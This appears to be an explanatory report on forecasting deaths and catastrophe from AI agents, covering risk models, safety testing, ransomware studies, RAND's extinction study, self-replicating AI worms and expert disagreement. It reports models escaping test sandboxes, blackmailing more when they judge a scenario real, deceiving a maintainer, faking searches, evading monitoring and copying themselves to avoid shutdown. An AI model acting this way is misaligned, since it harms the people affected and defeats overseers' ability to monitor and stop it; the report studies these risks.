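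An assessor using the workbook traces how a system's abilities, knowledge and access could each lead to harm. For each path, the assessor estimates likelihood and severity in broad bands, typically a factor of ten wide, and records the evidence and assumptions behind them. The broad bands are sensible because the data are poor, and a figure such as 0.04% would be more precise than anyone's knowledge allows. But the final answer may settle little, because multiplying estimates for five steps, each known only to within a factor of ten, gives a total that is uncertain by a factor of 100,000.

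Wisakanto and colleagues explain why methods built for power stations don't transfer easily to AI. Engineers can divide a power grid into generators, transformers and breakers, look up how often each one fails and combine the rates. A neural network has no such parts with known failure rates. Unlike a pump, an AI system can also find a path to failure that the assessor did not list. In July, for example, agents found previously unknown flaws in widely used software. An assessment that covers only the listed paths will therefore tend to underestimate the risk, unless the assessor adds a generous margin for the missing ones.

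SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has built more detailed models of the risk from cyberattacks that use AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) starts with the harm that cyberattacks would do without AI. Experts then estimate how AI changes each part of an attack, given an AI model's scores on hacking tests. A Bayesian network, a diagram of causes with a probability for each link, combines the estimates. Running it many times produces a range of results instead of a single number.

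SaferAI's method works best where there is a baseline. Criminals have attacked computers for decades, so an analyst can ask how much worse AI makes the problem. There is no such record for agents that attack on their own initiative, so the method suits misuse better than the kind of behaviour seen in July. The later stages of an attack might still look much the same in both cases.

Bayesian methods can also formally combine an expert's opinion with test results. Suppose an expert thinks an agent's failure rate is either 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000 and considers both equally likely. An agent that fails 1 in 100 tests would pass all of 300 tests only about 5% of the time, while one that fails 1 in 10,000 would do so 97% of the time. If the agent passes all 300, the expert should therefore reduce the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 5%.

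Now suppose the expert is choosing between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. At either rate, all 300 tests would almost certainly be clean, so the expert should barely move from 50%. For the rarest failures, which include most of the deadly ones, the result depends mainly on the expert's initial opinion. That opinion may be skewed. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that experts can give too much weight to a recent, widely reported failure, so estimates collected in the months after the July attack could be too high.

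*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which came out of a workshop and appeared in September 2026, lists how to validate and update risk models among the questions specialists have not yet answered.

### Tests that provoke failure

Safety testers try to provoke failures, which helps them find faults but makes the failure rate too high to use as a forecast of ordinary behaviour. For example, Anthropic put each of its Mythos models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and the model could solve most of them only by escaping, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Mythos 5.1 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 21% of the scenarios.

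When Anthropic monitored the model's other work, it found certain unwanted acts in fewer than 0.01% of responses. This figure and the 21% count different things, so their ratio is not a conversion rate. Still, multiplying 21% by the number of tasks people give the model each day would probably overestimate its misbehaviour enormously.

The obvious remedy is to test models on ordinary requests. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed the last reply and had a new model write its own. They counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies to forecast how often each would occur in real use, and checked the forecast after the new model's release. Their analysis covered about 1.3 million conversations.

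The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the true rates. For prohibited content whose frequency changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual tests on difficult prompts. This is some of the best evidence that AI companies can forecast misbehaviour.

However, the method was no more accurate than assuming the new model would misbehave as often as the old one, because many rates hardly changed. Its worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator and behaves as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but there were 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of the error to differences between their simulation and the real product, which engineers could fix.

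Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because their actions change files and websites. Williams and colleagues used a second AI model to simulate the responses of the agent's tools, drawing on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. The simulation became realistic enough that a third model did no better than chance at picking the real session from a pair.

Even so, ordinary use rarely contains the situations that matter most for human lives. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. A forecaster needs both provocative tests and samples of ordinary use, because the tests overestimate how often agents misbehave and the samples can miss rare disasters.

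### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it may be in a test. Williams and colleagues measured it by showing GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asking whether each came from a test. The model labelled 5.38% of real conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the records from each kind of traditional test. It identified most of the tests from obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

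A model that can recognise a test may not think about it during the task. In 1.2% to 26.8% of cases in alignment tests, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that it was being evaluated, compared with 0.018% of cases in real use. In simulated conversations, rates of awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

People usually assume that a model behaves better when it thinks it is being tested, which would make forecasts too low. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55% of the scenarios it called real and 6.5% of those it called tests. If a similar model recognised nine tests out of ten, testers would measure a blackmail rate of about 11%, one-fifth of the real rate.

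Tests can also exaggerate the danger if a model that believes it is in an exercise does things it would refuse to do to a real hospital. Mythos 5 published harmful code after concluding that the real internet was a simulation. The direction of the bias probably depends on the task, since a model may behave more honestly when it suspects a test of its honesty but show less restraint when it suspects a hacking exercise.

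Testers can look in a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, but the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. If a model suspects a test without writing that down, testers can't easily correct for the suspicion's effect on its behavior.

### Agents that fail together

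The rule of three works only if the runs are independent. The July agents' runs were not, because one agent's discovery changed what hundreds of others did.

Two companies that each run 1,000 agents a day could average the same number of misbehaving agents but face different risks. At the first, every agent has an independent 1% chance of misbehaving each day, so about ten do so daily, and staff can learn to handle them. At the second, there is a 1% chance each day that the agents find a way to communicate and all misbehave together, and otherwise none do. That also averages ten a day, but the company may go months without a problem and then face 1,000 misbehaving agents at once.

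After 100 days without a failure, the second company would have 100,000 clean runs but only 100 independent trials, one for each day, because its agents fail together. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 3% on the chance of a mass failure per day. The company could easily count every run as a separate trial and mistakenly conclude that the failure rate is below 0.003%. Treating connected agents as independent makes forecasts of large disasters too low, even when the average number of failures is right.

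Nuclear analysts also search plant records for periods when two safety systems were out of action at the same time. For example, a generator might fail its monthly test because of a fault that began just after the previous test. If the backup generator was out for maintenance for five days that month, the plant had neither generator on those days. Either outage alone might look minor. For AI agents, the equivalent would be to check whether the monitor was also failing when the agents misbehaved, especially if both run on the same model.

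### Unknown exposure

A forecast also requires the number of runs. Waymo publishes how many miles its cars drive, but outsiders have no equivalent figure for agents. Developers may know how many tasks their agents perform, but that total is of limited use unless they also know how many of those tasks involve systems such as hospital records or power controls.

The same evidence can look frightening or trivial depending on how many tasks agents carried out, and that number is missing. A misbehaviour rate of 0.01% means 100 cases a day if agents complete a million tasks a day, and 100,000 if they complete a billion. METR's 44 incidents could have come from a few thousand risky tasks or from hundreds of millions.

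The resulting error can go in either direction. People who react to a list of incidents without considering how many runs went well will tend to overestimate the risk per task. Undetected and unreported incidents make the count too low. Forecasts that ignore growth in the use of agents will also be too low. If hospitals use ten times as many agents next year, a forecast of harm based on this year's tasks will be ten times too low, even if the agents behave exactly as before.

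### Models that change every few months

Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside Anthropic's weakened sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 did so in 21%, and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, did so in 3.1%. With more than 1,800 scenarios, chance can't explain a fall from about 700 cases to fewer than 60. A forecast for Mythos 5.2 on the same test based on the Mythos 5 rate would have been more than 12 times too high.

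In this case, relying on an old model made the forecast too high. The fall may reflect better training, but Help Net Security also reports that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion that it was being tested, and did so more often than Claude models from earlier generations. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real settings harder to predict. The published rates don't show how much of the improvement would remain if the model believed nobody was testing it.

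A forecaster can't assume that the next model will behave better or worse just because it is more capable. In the UK institute's cheating tests, stronger models were no more likely to cheat than weaker ones. The institute attributes the differences between models mainly to how developers trained them. A new training method could therefore undo the progress as quickly as it was made.

The risk depends on what a model can do as well as how often it misbehaves. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, found that Mythos 5.2 discovered security flaws at roughly twice the rate of Mythos 5.1. In the hospital example, a lower tendency to break rules would make the second step less likely, while greater hacking skill could make the third and fourth more likely. If the chance of breaking a rule fell to a twelfth of its previous level but the chances of reaching a vital system and escaping notice each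 quadrupled, the overall risk would rise by a third.

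## What separates a computer intrusion from mass death

Tests can show how often an agent breaks into a computer, but not how often a break-in would kill someone. The best evidence on deaths comes from crimes and failures in which AI played little part. It also applies to agents because a hospital that loses its records has much the same problem whether a criminal, an agent or a careless engineer caused the loss.

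### Software failures and blackouts

In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed their computers. The crashes grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, small businesses and government offices around the world, according to Gulf News. Nobody appears to have published a count of deaths. That is mildly reassuring about brief failures, even very widespread ones, but CrowdStrike helped its customers repair their machines, whereas an attacker would try to keep them broken.

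In December 2015, hackers also cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers restored it within hours by operating equipment by hand, and nobody is known to have died.

Larger blackouts kill people. In August 2003 a software fault in an Ohio control room helped a local failure grow into a blackout that affected about 50 million people. The epidemiologists Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell estimated that the blackout caused about 90 additional deaths in New York City. In February 2021 a winter storm caused long power cuts in Texas, and the state's health department counted 246 deaths from the storm, most of them from cold.

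Both disasters killed more than fifty people although nobody had planned them. The Texas deaths also show that the death toll of a power cut depends heavily on the weather and on how long the power stays off. An attacker who wanted to kill people would have to stop engineers from restoring the supply, which is harder than interrupting it.

Access to a power company's office network doesn't automatically give an intruder control of its substations. In July, AI agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a software company. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, asked ABC News how a rural hospital or an energy grid could resist agents that had got into a company that well secured. This is a fair question about break-ins, but the summer's incidents provide no evidence about whether agents that got into a power company's network could then control its substations.

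### Patient deaths during ransomware attacks

Ransomware is malicious software that locks an organisation's computers until the organisation pays. In *Hacked to Pieces?*, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay measured how these attacks affect hospital patients. They identified 74 attacks affecting 163 American hospitals between 2016 and 2021, and linked them to records from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers older people.

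Hospitals can't predict when criminals will attack, so the patients there that day are close to a random sample of those who might have been. However, patients in hospital on any given day tend to be sicker than those who have recently gone home, because long stays are more likely to include that day. The researchers therefore also compared these two groups at hospitals in the same state that had not been attacked. For example, if the death rate were two percentage points higher among patients still in hospital at the attacked hospitals, and one point higher at the others, they would attribute one point to the attack.

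The actual difference in death rates was 0.77 percentage points, a relative increase of 21%. If the attacks had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 7% of the time. When the researchers compared the attacked hospitals with hospitals that were attacked later, the increase was 1.2 points, or 36%. In the abstract of the final version, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), the increase is 34–38%. About three in 100 hospitalised Medicare patients normally die, and about four in 100 die during an attack, according to SecureWorld (2024).

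Deaths rose more in the 31 most severe attacks, in which hospitals turned ambulances away or delayed care. The increase there was 1.3 to 1.9 points, which makes it more likely that the disruption itself was killing people. Among Black patients, deaths rose by about 2.2 points across all attacks.

Deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital did not rise in the same way, so some of the patients who died may have had only weeks to live. But the researchers counted only Medicare patients, which leaves out most younger people.

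The results give a rough idea of how large an attack would have to be to kill fifty people. An increase of 0.77 to 1.2 percentage points means one additional death for every 83 to 130 patients. The largest attack in the data affected 22 hospitals. If each had 100 of these patients in its beds (an invented figure), that attack would have caused about 17 to 26 deaths. An attack two to three times as large would have caused about fifty.

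Human criminals carried out those attacks and had an obvious motive. Anthony Aguirre told Gulf News that an AI system might have no clear motive to hack a hospital, but that people seeking ransom or political advantage could use AI to do it. For now, this makes hospital deaths more a risk of misuse than of misalignment. An agent pursuing some other goal could still cause such deaths by accident, for example by deleting a patient database to free up storage.

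### RAND's attempt to describe an extinction

RAND studied the most extreme case, whether AI could kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, who led the team of three, explains the method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team hypothesized that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove this with scenarios involving nuclear war, disease and climate change. They did not count disasters that left survivors able to rebuild.

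The team expected some people to survive a nuclear war, even if AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. The explosions would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to irradiate all usable farmland.

The RAND team found disease harder to dismiss as an extinction risk. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team thought a deliberately engineered pandemic might come closer to killing everyone, but that AI would then have to reach communities that had isolated themselves, even as the power stations and data centres it relied on were losing their staff. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the researchers' conclusion that they could not determine whether this was a likely extinction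 risk but "cannot rule out the possibility".

Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone either, because people could move towards the poles. But the team found that secret, industrial-scale production of much more powerful greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable. They said this might disprove their hypothesis, though they could not say how AI would help cause it.

In all three scenarios, AI would need four things:

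- the aim of causing extinction;
- control of the physical systems involved;
- the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its purpose;
- the ability to keep operating without human maintainers.

Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. The study is a good reason to doubt that extinction could happen quickly or by accident. It is weaker evidence about how likely extinction is, because a scenario that hasn't been proven to kill everyone might still do so.

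Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that the killing needn't be quick. Once people had permanently lost control, an AI could take as long as it liked and order some people to kill others. This could be true after a complete loss of control, when there would be no inspectors left to fool. But the objection assumes the step that sceptics find least likely, that an AI would gain control while people could still resist.

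Because RAND studied only extinction, its findings are less reassuring about a global catastrophe. A nuclear war that some people survived could still kill far more than a tenth of humanity, so the important question at that scale is whether AI could start one. The Sociable lists three ways the researchers considered: a government gives AI a part in the decision to launch, an AI deceives leaders with false messages or data, or an AI gets into weakly protected launch systems. Governments could prevent the first by keeping AI out of launch decisions.

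Researchers at RAND who separately studied how AI might cause a major war concluded that it probably won't do so directly, because nuclear deterrence, institutions and human oversight restrain leaders. Their conclusion depends on governments keeping that oversight. In the false alarm of 1980, people had time to compare one warning system with another. Governments would lose that protection if they automated the comparison to save a few minutes.

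Biological weapons are a more immediate concern because a terrorist could supply much of what the AI lacks, including a motive and the ability to do the physical work. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that current models already make such weapons more likely to be used. They criticise safety assessments that assume an amateur would be held back by a lack of tacit knowledge, meaning practical skill that can't be learned from written instructions. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical work to build a bomb. This is limited evidence about biology, but it shows that a determined amateur can sometimes do more than experts expect.

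### Robots, vehicles and weapons

An agent without a human accomplice would need machines to act for it. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes an August 2025 test of how far Claude could help people program robot dogs. Eight employees with no expertise in robotics were split at random into two teams, one of which could use Claude, and tried to get the robots to fetch beach balls. The team with Claude completed its tasks in about half the time, and only that team made substantial progress towards having a robot find and retrieve a ball by itself.

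With only two teams, some of the difference could have come from the people. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) identifies the model as Claude Opus 4.1, which is several generations older than today's models, so the result should be treated as a minimum for what agents can now do with robots. Still, fetching a ball with help from a team of engineers is very far from running a laboratory.

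Agents might also hijack existing machines. In Tom's Guide's *A cyber compromise could potentially translate into unsafe physical behavior*, Giuseppe Serio of Upstream, which sells security for connected vehicles, said that malicious AI software on a self-driving car could use up computing power and slow the detection of obstacles. But separate controllers often handle the steering and brakes, so an attacker who got into the main computer might not be able to steer the car. The danger is greater where the manufacturer has not separated these systems, or where many robots share one network. Serio's point about the safeguards is more convincing because he has a commercial interest in people taking the threat seriously.

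Military systems are a special case because they already connect software to weapons. An agent that altered the data in a targeting system might cause deaths without controlling a weapon, if officers trusted the system's output. The number of targets an officer has to approve in an hour therefore matters as much as the software's security, because it limits how long the officer can spend checking each one.

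Agents can therefore direct some physical action, but they mostly depend on people to carry it out or to connect the machines. An agent can also try to deceive people into helping, as Mythos 5 did with a software maintainer. Persuading one stranger to approve code is much easier than getting hundreds of people to build a weapon without any of them asking what it is for.

### Whether an agent could outlast its developer

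An agent can do much less damage if its developer can switch it off within an hour. Aguirre thinks an agent could avoid being switched off by renting or stealing computing power elsewhere. John Thickstun considers an AI takeover of the internet unrealistic because so few data centres could host the best models. He told Gulf News that a takeover would seem more realistic if there were evidence that such models could copy themselves onto other systems.

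In tests, AI models have quickly become better at copying themselves. In an early test by the AI Security Institute, none of seven leading models could complete every part of the process. In 2026 researchers tested models on the full task, from hacking a computer to starting a copy on it. Within a year, success rates rose from 6% to 81% for Anthropic's leading models and from 0% to 33% for OpenAI's, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*.

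Researchers in Toronto then showed that this doesn't always take a data centre. They built an AI worm, a program that spreads from one computer to the next without human help. According to the CleverHans Lab, it needed only a freely available model running on a single graphics processor. The researchers kept it in an isolated virtual network, as Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* notes. The worm is evidence against part of Thickstun's objection, but he meant the most capable models, which are much larger than the one used in Toronto.

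In October Anthropic tested whether AI models could spread on much cheaper hardware. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, estimate that small models may be only months from being able to spread between household devices such as smart ovens and streaming boxes. One small model got itself running on eight of nine types of hardware. In a separate test on eight simulated devices, a much larger model called GLM-5.2 completed the whole cycle of spreading from device to device. According to Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns*, it reached all eight in four of five trials, although the researchers had made the hacking easy by leaving the devices without passwords.

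A more important limit, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, is that no model in this test copied itself from one household device to another. GLM-5.2 was far too big for the devices, so it ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model on each. Models small enough to fit on the devices could not complete the cycle.

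The devices were also slow. Fifteen streaming boxes working together produced 0.39 tokens, or word fragments, per second, so they would take about 43 minutes to write a 1,000-token plan.

Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. Outside experts disagreed about how seriously to take this forecast. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, detected "vendor exaggeration", according to Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* (2026). Jessica Ji of Georgetown University said in the same report that the likelihood was unknown but not zero. Chris Canal, whose company tests AI models, told Engadget for *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that he would have guessed the summer of 2027, only about half a year later.

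These results weaken Thickstun's claim that replication is unrealistic, but his point about the best models still holds for household devices. The models most able to plan a serious attack need expensive hardware, whose owners have good reasons to notice when someone else is using it. Models small enough to hide in a streaming box are much less capable. Aguirre's agent could avoid this problem by renting a powerful server, but a leading commercial model would first have to get its weights out of the company that guards them. People can download open models such as GLM-5.2, so Aguirre's scenario is easiest to imagine with them.

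A worm on household devices might also spread slowly enough for people to respond. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of infected devices to take days to double. A worm that started on one device would need 21 doublings to reach about two million, the size of an existing botnet called Kimwolf. That would take nine weeks if each doubling took three days.

Even a worm that nobody could remove would not necessarily hurt anyone. In 2016 criminals used Mirai, a botnet of routers and cameras, to knock Amazon, PayPal and other large sites offline for many users. Sony estimated that it lost about $2.7 million in revenue, according to Engadget. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* reports that a small group of experts expected tens of billions of dollars in annual financial damage if the ability to make AI worms became widely available. Persistence matters for human lives mainly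 because it would give a dangerous agent more time and take away the easiest way to stop it.

### Attack and defence

An AI that finds software flaws can help criminals break in and help software companies make repairs. In April 2026 Anthropic held back a model called Mythos Preview, which could find more than ten thousand flaws in software that people believed to be highly secure, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Once a repair is available, the risk depends on how quickly each organisation installs it.

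If attackers and defenders discover a flaw on the same day, a hospital that takes two years to fix it is exposed about a hundred times as long as a large technology company that fixes it in a week. Gulf News reports that schools, hospitals and water treatment systems can take years to patch software and build defences. Some household devices never get a fix. The security expert Bruce Schneier told Scripps News that the way to patch a home router is to throw it away and buy a new one. AI could therefore make the best-defended companies safer but hospitals less safe.

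Spare capacity at nearby hospitals has saved many lives so far. During the ransomware attacks, these hospitals took in nearly all the emergency patients who would otherwise have gone to the attacked hospitals, and McGlave and colleagues found no increase in deaths at the nearby hospitals. The attacked hospitals had their usual number of patients again within two to three weeks. But nearby hospitals can take in these patients only if their own computers work. If agents attacked every hospital in a region at once, they would remove that spare capacity, and deaths could rise much faster than the number of hospitals attacked.

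People can also stop a runaway AI by cutting the power, as Schneier and other sceptics point out. But even after they have found the agent, this is hard to do if it is running on a computer that a hospital needs to keep patients alive. Serio makes a similar point about vehicles, which have to stop safely before anyone shuts them down.

Internet providers could notice an AI worm spreading, because copying its model to each new device means sending several gigabytes of data. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* explains that a worm would have to spread more slowly to stay hidden. Providers could then warn customers and restrict the infected devices, as they did successfully against Mirai.

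Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, who studied Mirai, told Engadget that AI will change the economics of attack and defence without creating a new kind of attack. He thinks even misbehaving agents will struggle against devices with good passwords and up-to-date software. He is probably right about devices whose owners take these precautions, but his argument is least reassuring for the many hospitals and utilities that have known to do so for years and still haven't.

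Defenders can also use agents to watch networks and repair flaws faster than people could. After the July attack, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for every defender to have broad access to AI. This would help small hospitals most if someone ran the systems for them. But OpenAI's staff misjudged the warnings from their monitoring in July, so better detection will save lives only if people act on the warnings.

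### The scales that present systems could reach

Today's agents could plausibly cause single deaths. They have shown they can break into organisations, and an attack that disables a large hospital's computers probably kills someone. An event that kills fifty people is also plausible, but it would take an attack on dozens of hospitals or a long power cut in freezing weather. In both cases the most likely culprit is a person using agents, because that person would have a reason to choose the target and to continue once defenders responded.

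Hospital attacks alone could not come close to a global catastrophe. If every American hospital lost its computers on a day when 600,000 people were in hospital, about 5,000 to 7,000 of them would die as a result, at the death rates from the ransomware study. If having no working hospitals nearby made the effect ten times worse, up to about 70,000 would die. That would be a disaster, but a global catastrophe would kill more than ten thousand times as many.

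A blackout that lasted for months across several continents could kill far more people by cutting off water, food and heating. Nothing like it has happened, so past blackouts can't show how many would die. An attacker would have to keep repair crews from restoring power in thousands of places for weeks, and no agent has shown it can do that.

Nuclear war and engineered pandemics are the more plausible ways to kill a tenth of humanity. With present systems, both would depend heavily on people. A government would have to trust AI with launch decisions, or a group would have to use it to help make a biological weapon. An agent acting alone would have to be much better at physical work or at deceiving many people for a long time.

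Extinction would require even more. Of RAND's four conditions, the ability to operate without human maintainers is probably the one today's systems are furthest from meeting. An AI that killed everyone would have to run power stations and replace broken chips itself, and today's agents can't do either.

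## Why experts disagree and how far their probabilities can be trusted

Much of the spread in expert estimates arises because experts were asked different questions, but superforecasters and AI specialists also disagreed in the 2022 tournament, where they answered the same ones. Some readers of the results suspected that the superforecasters had never absorbed the arguments for AI risk, while others suspected that the specialists talked mostly to people who shared their fears. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested both explanations by having people from the two sides debate for eight weeks.

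### Eight weeks of argument

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe an adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. They recruited eleven sceptics and eleven "concerned" participants. The sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of extinction through AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the organisers expected to put it above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, had recommended or approved the specialists.

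Every participant estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. The sceptics read the case for concern and questioned specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Participants debated in an online forum, and every two weeks each had a call with someone from the other side in which both had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

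The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. At the end, the highest estimate among the sceptics (2%) was still below the lowest in the concerned group (2.4%). Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to how governments and the public had responded to recent AI progress, rather than to anything the sceptics had said.

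Each side could state the other's best arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main problem. Small shifts are also common when researchers collaborate with their opponents. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants said beliefs had changed, 24% said they had not, and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

The organisers chose these participants because they disagreed, so the 167-fold gap between 20% and 0.12% doesn't show the spread of opinion among experts in general. The study is more useful for finding out why two well-informed groups still disagree.

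### What the two groups expected by 2030

The participants looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers by 2030 would change their estimates for 2100. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas and made forecasts on the most promising. The table gives the median forecasts for seven of them.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to the alignment problem | 5% | 5% |
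| International agreements enforce a pause in AI development of at least six months | 5% | 3% |
| One US party's voters are at least twice as likely as the other's to call AI a top priority | 20% | 20% |
| A developer tries to disable a costly AI system after it seeks power | 30% | 5% |
| The US government requires tests before AI systems are deployed | 80% | 10% |
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade being switched off | 25% | 1% |
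| AI kills large numbers of people in two separate events, the second worse than the first | 5% | 0.25% |

The groups also gave similar forecasts for progress in AI coding (65% and 70%). The sceptics thought it more likely than the concerned group did that AI would solve new mathematical problems (20% against 10%), which it has since done. But neither side treated this as important evidence about catastrophe. The median concerned participant would put the probability of catastrophe at 20% if AI solved such problems and 24% if it didn't.

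The question about METR did the most to narrow the gap between the two sides. The median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1% if METR found all three abilities, and the median concerned participant's would fall from 25% to about 23% if it didn't. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would remove only about 5% of the disagreement between a typical pair, or roughly one percentage point out of 23.

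Part of the reason is that a consistent forecaster's estimate today must equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can't expect more than a 10% chance of moving to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. Sceptics this confident will therefore expect almost any single piece of news to change their estimate very little.

Events in the summer of 2026 may already have settled one of the study's questions. OpenAI withdrew the main model behind the July attack, and the study counts autonomous hacking by an AI as power-seeking behaviour. A strict judge could object that OpenAI had told the agents to hack, or that withdrawing a model isn't the same as disabling it. But even if the event counts, the 2023 forecasts imply that the median sceptic would now be at 0.2% and the median concerned participant at 30%. Both sides would be more worried than before,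 and further apart in percentage points.

### The differences that remained

The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group an 88% chance, that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of cognitive work by 2100. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

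The sceptics thought that a long tail of important tasks would still need people, and that robots would improve more slowly than software. They also put the chance that society would build such powerful AI but not use it widely at 20%, compared with the concerned group's 4%. Companies' rapid adoption of agents since 2023 is some evidence against that possibility, although today's agents are much less capable than the AI described in the question.

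The groups also disagreed about whether advanced AI would develop goals that lead to human deaths, whether killing everyone would remain difficult, and how well society would respond. The difficulty of killing the last survivors explains only a little of the gap. The medians were still 32% and 1% when the question was whether AI would kill more than 60% of people within five years.

The two groups were closer on a wider set of harms. The concerned group saw a 40% chance, and the sceptics a 30% chance, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives miserable within the next thousand years. For the period before 2100, their estimates were 35% and 7.6%. Many of the sceptics therefore expected serious trouble eventually, and several described their own low estimates as worryingly high.

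These forecasts reflected a disagreement about what counts as normal. The sceptics reasoned from how slowly the world usually changes and how often elaborate predictions fail. The concerned group reasoned from the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. One concerned participant pointed out that sceptics list everything that must go wrong for humanity to die, while the concerned list everything that must go right for it to survive. If each list has five independent steps with a 50% chance each, the sceptics' approach gives a 3% chance of extinction and the concerned group's gives 97%.

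Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued about which approach deserves more trust. One thought the concerned group had to rely on theory because they were predicting a break with the past, whereas sceptics could simply point to the historical record. Another replied that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people with a good forecasting record strongly suggests an argument is weak. This reply is somewhat convincing, but it depends on those people being good at forecasting AI in particular.

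Each side also trusted its own kind of expert. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates by 2030, the median concerned participant would lower their own estimate to 6%, while the median sceptic wouldn't change theirs. If the tournament's superforecasters raised their median estimate for extinction through AI to 5%, the median sceptic would move to 1%. So a new argument may have to convince some of a group's own members before the rest take it seriously.

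### Whether sceptics know the arguments

The sceptics in that study had read far more about AI risk than most AI researchers have. Field (2025) surveyed 111 academics, engineers and safety researchers about their knowledge of the subject in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* A third had never heard of the alignment problem or knew only its name, and 63% were equally unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, the argument that MIRI applies to superintelligence. Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of it, but this conflicts with the full results, in which 37% knew at least a little about it.

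The least worried respondents tended to know the least about these ideas and were more likely to see AI as a tool that people can always switch off. Field concludes that better communication should begin with the basic concepts, which assumes that sceptics would worry more if they knew more.

That may be true of some, but people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, so the worry could come before the knowledge. Someone can also understand that a machine might resist being switched off without knowing the technical term. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship in Cambridge. The most worried respondents were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning, so a sceptic could use the same survey to argue that these respondents need to learn more about how AI works.

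The adversarial collaboration is better evidence on this point, though it involved few people. Its sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and could explain instrumental convergence, yet they hardly changed their estimates. Ignorance therefore doesn't explain why they stay at 0.12%, though it may explain why some researchers have no opinion about AI risk.

Some respondents to the same survey were both sceptical and concerned. Although 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, 77% said that technical researchers should be concerned about them.

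### Odds and percentages

The public's estimates of extinction risk are hard to trust because they depended on the format in which people answered. Discussion under *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* drew attention to a survey by the tournament's organisers in which people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. A difference that large would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million.

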